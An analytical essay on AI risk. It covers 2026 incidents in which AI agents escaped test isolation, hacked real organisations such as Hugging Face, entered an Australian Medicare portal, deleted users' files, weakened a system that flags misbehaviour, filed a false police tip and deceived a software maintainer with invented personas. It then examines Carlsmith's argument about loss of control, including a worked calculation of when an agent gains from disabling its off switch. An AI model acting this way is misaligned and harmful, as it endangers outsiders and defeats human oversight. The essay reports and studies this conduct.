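E = ½ × m × v²

Tiangong Ultra averaged 11.3 metres per second in its 8.86-second sprint. A robot moving at that speed has (11.3 / 1.4)², or about 65 times, the kinetic energy of a robot of equal mass walking at 1.4 metres per second. The table applies the formula to a 75 kg robot. Its last row assumes a robot 1.7 metres tall with its weight spread evenly from head to foot.

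| Movement | Energy |
|---|---|
| Creeping at 0.35 m/s | 5 joules |
| Walking at 1.4 m/s | 74 joules |
| Running at 11.3 m/s | 4,790 joules |
| Toppling over from a standing position | 625 joules |

If the robot ran into a person of its own weight and the two moved off together, only half of this energy would go into the collision, and the rest would carry them forward.

Cutting the power is the usual emergency response to a dangerous robot arm, where brakes can hold the joints still. It is a poor way to stop a two-legged robot, as the last row shows. A standing humanoid would fall with more than eight times the energy it has when walking, and in the example its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second.

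Designers could make the robot kneel before it shuts down, but kneeling takes time and working motors, and a robot that has just malfunctioned may have neither. A child or frail person beside it might also be unable to move away fast enough.

### Humanoid accidents and the Figure AI lawsuit

Most publicly recorded incidents involving humanoid robots are mishaps at demonstrations and competitions, such as the weightlifting robot that fell onto the judges' table in Beijing. A court case in California involves more serious claims, none of which have been proven.

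Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American robot maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025. He alleges that he warned executives that the company's robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). He says he gave this warning to the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg (Newsio, 2025). His lawyers say the company fired him in September, days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints".

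The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door, according to The Rundown Robotics. Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls* reports that Figure AI denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.

The lawsuit raises both whether Figure AI dismissed Gruendel unlawfully and whether its robots are dangerous, and a ruling on the first would not necessarily settle the second. Both sides have money at stake, since investors valued the company at $39 billion two months before he sued. His claim about force is physically plausible, because robots already match or exceed human strength at some joints. But that claim concerns what a robot could do to a person, while the gash he alleges was in a door.

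### The Hugging Face intrusion

AI agents can do harm without a body. The most serious known case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

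The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took passwords, other access keys and a limited amount of private data. Some agents copied private test data into a public collection. Agents also gained full control of a group of research computers inside OpenAI. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. In its August 2026 investigation, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

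OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour partly to impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the intrusion. The agents rarely gave up, and they looked for answers elsewhere and took greater risks the longer they worked.

Training probably made this worse. If an automated grader misses a cheat, known as reward hacking, the model still gets its reward and becomes more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, and that the training had reinforced it.

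The attack was an attempt to cheat, but it could not have improved the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check that. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face, in many cases for days.

The agents also influenced one another. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, the working notes a model makes as it reasons, that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Other agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. The group was poorly coordinated, with some agents blocking others' work and ignoring requests to pause.

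OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July.

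OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products. It later found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could make its model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during this test. It says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI made these estimates itself, after it knew what to look for, so the safeguards might work less well against unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

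### Anthropic's intrusions and the UK test runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. It found that in six of those runs, its Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

That is about one run in 23,500, or about 43 intrusions per million runs. But the rate depends heavily on how often a test happens to give the agents a route to real systems, so it can't be used to predict how agents behave in other settings.

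Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected to the internet. The models therefore mostly treated the real computers they found as part of the exercise. Three models reacted differently when evidence suggested the computers were real.

| Model | Damage | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
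|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Access keys and several hundred rows of a company's data, over four runs | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and a security firm's access keys | Suspected it was on the real internet, then argued itself out of this |
| An internal research model | One company's application, after a scan of roughly 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

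Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded from the computers' 2026 date that someone had staged the environment. It never reconsidered this conclusion, even when real computers began to install its software.

Anthropic sees the incidents more as a failure in how people ran the tests than as misalignment. The false instructions support that view for much of what happened, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic also suggests that newer models may behave better, since only the newest one stopped. It rightly treats this as tentative, because the three models faced different situations.

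In the UK tests, the internet access was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test, against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

That makes 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These counts may exaggerate how much the models differ, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and reused them.

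In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American reports that AISI considers this its clearest example of an agent acting in a sustained and possibly deceptive way towards a real person without being instructed to.

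AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It accepts part of the blame because it had switched off the developers' safeguards and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. An error in some runs also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still broke the limits, so the error can't be the whole explanation. AISI doesn't yet know when the agent realised its actions were real.

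### Medicare and other cases without a hacking task

Those agents had all been told to hack something, even if they chose the wrong targets, but an OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website on 18 June 2026 had not. It was researching public spending on medicine when it got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

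It obtained statistics that were not public. OpenAI says it accessed no personal health records, and Albanese said there was no evidence that it had. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a public address. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

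Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites.

An OpenAI agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical, and that an automated grader marked some of its answers correct. Another OpenAI model found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it, reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned the money.

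Other developers' agents have also caused trouble. A Google Gemini model broke into three companies in May, again because a test was set up incorrectly, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a killing. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026). A false tip can send officers after an innocent person, so this agent put someone outside the technology industry at risk without breaking into anything.

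An experiment in October adds to the evidence that impossible tasks are dangerous. The research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to maths problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. About 40 agents then searched the website of Epoch AI, which owns the maths test, for administrators' passwords and other confidential material. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Gemini 4 Argon, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The experiment had no comparison group with a solvable task, but the result fits what OpenAI and AISI found.

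Paying users of a finished product have also lost data. In July, several software developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and entire databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

### Whether the agents were seeking power

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says "significant loss of control events" are already happening. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that he pointed to the OpenAI computers that the agents took over. A United Nations panel on AI also uses the term "loss of control" for systems that people cannot reliably direct or constrain. For several days in July, OpenAI was not directing or constraining its agents, but it didn't know what they were doing, and it stopped the tests once it found out. A more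 capable group of agents might have been harder to stop.

Some of the agents' behaviour resembles power-seeking. During the Hugging Face attack, certain agents stopped their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the whole group. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a system that flags misbehaviour, and said it had no satisfying explanation (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

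A plan to take power would require a goal that lasted beyond the test, and investigators have found no such goal. The OpenAI agents were trying to get a passing score. METR, which has no stake in OpenAI's reputation, concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Anthropic saw no sign in its runs that a model was pursuing its own goal or trying to copy itself elsewhere. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

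These conclusions rest partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that drives their behaviour. That reasoning is still some evidence, since it contains admissions that a model hiding its intentions would have left out. Agents can also do damage without planning to seize power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, took its data and passwords for the sake of an exam.

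### How disclosure distorts the record

Developers decide most of what the public learns about these cases. The security company Manifold compiled 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Manifold sells protection against AI agents, so it benefits from alarm, but the long delays in the Medicare and cryptocurrency cases are consistent with its figures.

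Outsiders also found that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German website for programmers. The company acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Victims may not notice such incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July did not know that Claude had been inside their systems.

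The number of known cases has risen quickly, but that doesn't prove agents are misbehaving more often, because developers began searching their old records only after the Hugging Face attack. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". That phrase covers more than break-ins, so the figure isn't a count of hacked organisations.

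Measuring whether the problem is growing would require developers to report every incident under the same rules, along with the number of runs and the safeguards in use. Australia is considering a law that would make developers report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one.

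## The argument that people could lose control of a strategically superior AI

Investigators found no lasting goal behind the break-ins of 2026, and the developers could switch their agents off once they knew what was happening. The argument that people could lose control for good is about AI systems that do have lasting goals and that plan better than the people trying to stop them. It has six steps:

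1. Companies or governments will build AI that is strategically superior to people.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals over long periods.
3. Some of the goals will be misaligned.
4. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
5. Strategic superiority could defeat human resistance.
6. People would try to correct the problem too late.

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even harmless-looking goals can lead to harmful behaviour. Bostrom built a general case on this idea in *Superintelligence*, and Carlsmith put a probability on each premise of a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Yudkowsky and Soares made the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think superintelligence would almost certainly bring disaster, whereas Carlsmith thinks the argument could fail at almost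 any step.

### Building AI that plans over long periods

To meet Carlsmith's standard, a system would have to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It would also have to make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is reasonably accurate about what the system could gain from power over people. A system could meet this standard without being superintelligent. In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that systems that meet it would be possible and affordable by 2070.

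The *International AI Safety Report* concluded that present AI systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would first have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents that misbehaved in the summer of 2026 did several of these things, though crudely.

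Skill alone does not give an AI system long-term goals. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no later goal that power would serve, however clever its answer. But Carlsmith gave an 80% chance that developers would have strong incentives to build systems that plan, because so much valuable work seems to require planning. He assigned the other 20% mainly to the possibility that collections of specialised tools would do the work just as well. That looks less likely now than it did in 2021, since AI companies sell agents and compete to build ones that can finish longer tasks.

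The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI would become superior through runaway growth. He points to two limits that growth models also include: inputs are scarce, and ideas get harder to find. He adds that large increases in computing power have often improved performance only modestly. He thinks claims of explosive growth therefore need strong evidence, which their defenders have not supplied. METR's report on Anthropic is some evidence against his view, but it comes from only one company.

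The argument holds even if Thorstad is right, because AI that improved steadily for 30 years could still end up planning better than people. Carlsmith deliberately avoids assuming a sudden jump, a self-improving system or a single developer far ahead of the rest. Slow growth would delay the danger and make it easier to see coming, which matters a great deal for whether people could correct it.

### Goals that developers did not intend

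Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any goal. On this view, a very intelligent system would not necessarily work out what is right and do it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not lead it to see that it ought to win or to reduce poverty instead.

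The thesis shows only that bad goals are possible. We have reason to expect them because developers of present systems don't write goals directly into them. They reward behaviour they can measure, and keep whatever system performs well. If they penalise a model each time they catch it lying, the training might produce a model that doesn't lie or one that tells only the lies they can't detect, and both would get the same score.

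Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems rather than build them, and they compare training with evolution. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. In the same way, they argue, a trained system could end up with a goal loosely related to what its developers rewarded and, once powerful enough, satisfy it in ways nobody wanted.

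The comparison between evolution and AI training is useful but loose, because developers test systems for unwanted goals and retrain the ones that fail, which evolution did not do. Carlsmith also points out that a system can be safe without perfect goals, as long as it doesn't seek power in the situations it encounters. A system with slightly wrong goals might never do so if it has short tasks, little access and close monitoring. This is one reason he gave only a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use.

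Developers also have good reasons not to release a system that obviously misbehaves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the market leader, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and set a date to shut down. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

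Carlsmith accepts that usefulness is a real constraint, but he thinks it could also tempt people to take risks. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees design vaccines and win elections for anyone who gives them the right rewards, but they would seize power if they saw a good chance. In a pandemic, the pressure to use them would be enormous, and politicians or companies that refused would lose to those that used them.

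The comparison with cars is weakest for a system that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to gain power. Customers and regulators learn that a car drives badly when it crashes, but a system that passed every test would give them no such warning. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although war is where governments might be most willing to deploy a system before they understood it.

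### Why many goals lead to the same behaviour

*The Basic AI Drives* is the classic argument that most goals would give an AI system reason to seek power, which makes misaligned goals much more dangerous. Omohundro expects any sufficiently advanced AI system to have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted", including protecting itself from harm and acquiring resources. Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for the broader idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. A system meant to cure a disease and a system meant to raise a company's share price could both use more money and computers, and neither can succeed after someone switches it off.

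A simple calculation shows how this works and where it stops working. Suppose an AI agent has a five-year task, and its operators have a 10% chance of shutting it down each year. Its chance of finishing is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

If the agent could secretly disable the off switch, it would be sure to finish. But if there is a 50% chance that its operators will catch it and shut it down immediately, its chance of finishing is only 50%, and it does better by leaving the switch alone. Tampering improves its chance of finishing only if the chance of getting caught is below 41%.

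*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes this point more generally. Classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that an AI system could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, seeking power carries risks as well as rewards, and a misaligned system may do better by cooperating. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. The agent in the example would leave the switch alone this year and disable it after an upgrade that cut its chance of getting caught to 20%, even though its goal had not changed.

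Yann LeCun rejects the idea that intelligence leads to a wish for control. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because they descend from social animals that competed for rank and mates. They argued that AI, which lacks this ancestry, would not have the same drive unless someone put it there.

Instrumental convergence doesn't require a drive to dominate, though. Stuart Russell replied that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it's switched off, so the task itself gives it a reason to stay on. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

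LeCun is right that limited goals help. A robot with ten minutes to fetch one cup of coffee has little use for a data centre. But he and the pessimists are partly discussing different kinds of AI. He favours a design in which engineers write the objectives and safeguards explicitly, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry about trained systems whose goals nobody wrote. His answer would be much more reassuring if the leading companies were building the kind of AI he favours.

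*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims, which makes the evidence easier to sort. The incidents of 2026 are fairly good evidence that training can produce behaviour developers don't want, but weaker evidence of power-seeking.

### Whether better strategy would be enough

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to take control of the world. He was especially interested in a single AI project pulling so far ahead that no rival could resist it. Carlsmith thinks people could lose control without any such winner. He notes that chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no single person or country rules it. People could likewise end up powerless among many competing AI systems.

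He lists ways such systems might gain power. They could break into computers, steal or earn money, and rent computing power to run more copies of themselves. They could influence elections, weaken institutions or develop new weapons. Much of this could be peaceful, since they could also gain money and influence by selling useful services.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence to a chess game against a much stronger program. A beginner can't predict the program's moves but can safely predict that it will win. They consider it a mistake to demand to know exactly how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, because people might block a method they could foresee.

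That is a fair answer to someone who says no method exists, but a much weaker reason for near-certainty. The beginner's confidence comes from thousands of chess games between stronger and weaker players, and nobody has seen a contest between a superintelligence and a civilisation. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas people would start with the armies, the factories and the off switches.

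Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people's power comes much more from technology than from their brains. Modern humans have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and they don't think it would be meaningfully more capable than those people.

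Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested, and neither has clearly failed. Superforecasters still led ForecastBench in early 2026. AI has raised more money for charity than professional canvassers could, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier donation test because people often give to charity willingly.

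They also think there are many ways to control a system without perfecting its goals. Operators can audit it, monitor it, give it access only to what a task requires, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on AI's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better algorithm doesn't give an AI the authority to transfer a bank's money.

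These controls are the most practical part of their case, but they depend on people applying them properly, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face intrusion. *AI is not normal technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, that doesn't make it continuous with older technologies or show that the same methods will control it.

People who rely on AI for their defence also need to know that they can trust it. If the defending systems were trained in the same way as the attacking ones, they might share their faults. If people had even moderately capable systems that they could trust, a rogue system would face strong opposition. Carlsmith expects a world with such systems to have better defences than the world of 2021, and he notes that a system able to beat the best individual might not be able to beat the best organisations. He gave a 40% chance that, if power-seeking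 had already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, it would go on to disempower humanity.

### Power stations, chip factories and human hands

A strategically superior AI would still run on chips in a building and use electricity from a grid that people operate. AI Impacts argues that an AI system that suddenly killed everyone in a society like the present one would probably doom itself too.

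Without people to maintain it, an AI system might not fail at once. Solar panels can work for years without staff, and the system would not need a chip factory right away, though it would need one running before too many of its own chips broke. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, about half would be left after six and a half years and about 12% after 20 years.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes a "completely self-sufficient AI population", which could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Its robots would have to maintain the power supply and replace worn-out machines. For the population to grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the chips and construct the buildings to house them. In January 2026 she thought such a population was more likely than not within ten years and possible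 within five.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, thinks it will take much longer. The two explain their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Date of self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years | Median of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 |
| Chance that it never happens | No figure | 10% to 20% |
| Main weakness of robots | More likely their "brains" than their bodies | Hands, energy use, durability and repair |
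| People needed to support an AI population shortly before then | Perhaps thousands, alongside millions of robots | Perhaps tens of millions |

Lee particularly emphasises repair. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours before it breaks, and fixing it takes 20 hours of robot labour, including making the parts. Repairs then take up a fifth of the robots' working time. If fixing it took more than 100 hours, the robots could not maintain their numbers, and there would be nobody to run the power stations. A human worker can last for decades, and minor injuries such as a cut finger heal by themselves.

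He also doubts that AI would have the necessary knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of what the workers know is specific to one machine and has never been written down. If an AI system took 20 years to restart the factories, and its chips failed at the rate supposed above, it would have lost almost nine-tenths of its computers by then.

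Cotra replies that companies would train AI on such knowledge before any catastrophe, because they badly want more chips and there are too few skilled workers to make them. More capable AI might also learn an unfamiliar job from textbooks and trial and error, doing it poorly at first. Both replies are plausible for chip factories, where automation could be very profitable, but less convincing for the thousands of smaller industries that supply the factories. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of the work, but someone still has to be there to do the other 1%.

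Cotra thinks a superintelligence could instead design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, so it would not need humanoid robots. Lee thinks this might take decades of new research. Neither has much evidence, because the technology does not exist.

An AI system could use people before robots could do everything. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and threats as ways to get people to work for it. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical work. Dictators have always ruled while depending on other people's labour.

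Lee agrees that a society could in theory run on an AI model's decisions, carried out by people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace everyone. He doubts that those people would put up with it.

People might help an AI system without realising it. A technician could replace a broken power supply in a data centre, for her usual pay, without knowing that an AI system placed the order. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superhuman persuasion offer little reassurance here, because the system isn't asking her to act against her own interests. The main protection is that she and her colleagues could stop once they found out. To keep their help, the system would have to hide its aims, divide its opponents or make stopping too dangerous.

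The physical difficulties are greatest if the aim is to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, describes a 2025 study of that problem in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, not whether it would try.

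They concluded that nuclear war probably could not kill everyone. Even if all of the more than 12,000 warheads exploded, some people would survive, because humans are too numerous and too widely scattered. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.99994% of eight billion people to leave only 5,000 alive. A combination of engineered diseases might come close, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves.

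Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, such as the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. People make more plastic than that by weight each year, but the AI would have to produce the gases without anyone stopping it.

Vermeer's team found that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of causing it, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and stay hidden long enough, and the ability to keep operating without people. They thought it plausible that someone could create such a system, perhaps unintentionally. The study is good evidence that causing extinction with known technologies would be very difficult. It provides little evidence about a superintelligence that invented new ones, and the team deliberately excluded outcomes such as social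 collapse, in which most people might die or lose all control.

Robot timelines therefore affect some dangers more than others. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* calls self-sufficiency a requirement for any durable takeover, since an AI system would undermine its own survival by harming the people who maintain it. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* estimates that the robotic infrastructure would need to reach roughly the size of the world economy, which would be hard to hide. If AI became strategically superior in 2028, it would depend on people until about 2036 on Cotra's forecast and about 2076 on Lee's median.

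The AI might shorten that period. According to a summary of *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan...*, she expects systems that outperform the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. These systems could use human labour to build robots, then do without it within another one to two years. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, but that rate applies only after robots have taken over the work. Until then, slow progress in robotics protects people much better from extinction than from an AI system that rules them and uses their labour.

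### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith combined his judgments into one estimate for 2070. His premises divide the argument slightly differently from the six steps above, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column shows what his estimate would be if the premise in that row were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

| Premise | Probability | Total if this premise were certain |
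|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 12.8% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

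The total is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

An existential catastrophe here means a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential, so it can happen without extinction. The two premises at 40% matter most because they have the most room to change. If safe systems turned out to be easy to build, and the premise that they are hard to build fell from 40% to 10%, the total would drop to 1.3%. If the first two premises were certain, as someone impressed by the AI agents of 2026 might think, the total would rise to 9.9% even if views about alignment stayed the same.

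In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had already found that low and high guesses for the premises could produce anything from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had in mind. He also warned that the people he talked to most about the subject were unusually worried about it.

Multiplying the probabilities of many stages can mislead, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People rarely feel sure enough to give any stage 95% or 99%, so adding stages tends to lower the final estimate. An author could make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Three stages at 80% each give 51%, and six give 26%.

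People can also forget that each stage assumes the earlier ones. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability. In the hard case, each of three premises has a 90% chance of being true, and in the easy case each has a 10% chance. Each premise on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. But the right answer is:

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

Someone who learns that the first premise is true should become much more worried about the other two. Carlsmith makes his probabilities conditional on the earlier premises to account for this, but he admits that it is hard to imagine properly what one would believe after learning that those premises were true.

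As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%. He already knew the first answer, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. He also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance if someone built such a system out of curiosity rather than a strong incentive. The product is therefore a lower bound on his own estimate, to which he would have added a percentage point or two.

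But using fewer stages can hide how many things must go wrong. The calculation is most useful for finding where two people disagree. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 40% can compare their estimates for each stage, and may discover that they disagree only about whether safe systems are hard to build.

### Why the date matters

The last step of the argument, that correction would come too late, depends most on when strategically superior AI arrives. Carlsmith expects people to notice misaligned behaviour in weak systems first and to correct it. Such warnings should lead to recalls, new laws and better research. The companies' pauses in 2026 were a small example of such a response.

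He gives several reasons not to rely on this. Developers may fix the behaviour they saw without fixing the goal that caused it. As systems get better at predicting what their developers will detect, the warnings could become rarer even if the goals are no better. And some developers may carry on despite the warnings, which puts pressure on the careful ones. He compares the problem with climate change. A scientist calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, and emissions are still a problem. But governments have done better at restricting human cloning, and nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors.

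Yudkowsky and Soares think people would get only one attempt at controlling a strategically superior AI. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but people could not study the failure of a system that had already defeated them. Tests on weaker systems would help only if the results carried over to a system that could defeat people, and that system would face a choice the weaker ones never had. Carlsmith is less pessimistic because he expects failures of increasing severity, many of which people could contain. His view is more plausible if AI improves gradually, but it would differ little from theirs if AI went from worker-level to strategically superior within months.

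An early date would leave less time to prepare. Researchers need to learn how to check a system's goals as well as its behaviour. Governments need inspectors, laws and agreements with rivals. Companies and public services need to repair the weaknesses that AI hackers could exploit. Some hospitals and power stations replace their equipment only every few decades. People would have had about two years to prepare since the Hugging Face intrusion if strategically superior AI arrived in 2028, or 16 years if it arrived in 2042.

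AI could speed up some of this work. If safety researchers needed ten years from 2026 and AI tripled their pace from 2028, the remaining eight years of work would take less than three. AI companies are counting on something like this. But AI would also speed up the research that makes systems more capable, and people would have to trust the AI's safety findings before they had a reliable way to check its goals. AI would do much less to speed up writing a treaty or replacing a city's electrical equipment.

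If a strategically superior AI arrived early, people would have one advantage, because it would still need human workers almost everywhere. If it arrived in 2045, mines, ports and weapons might already run without people. A later date is safer only if people use the extra years to build defences faster than they hand over the physical economy.

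## Dangers that do not require loss of control: misuse and concentrated power

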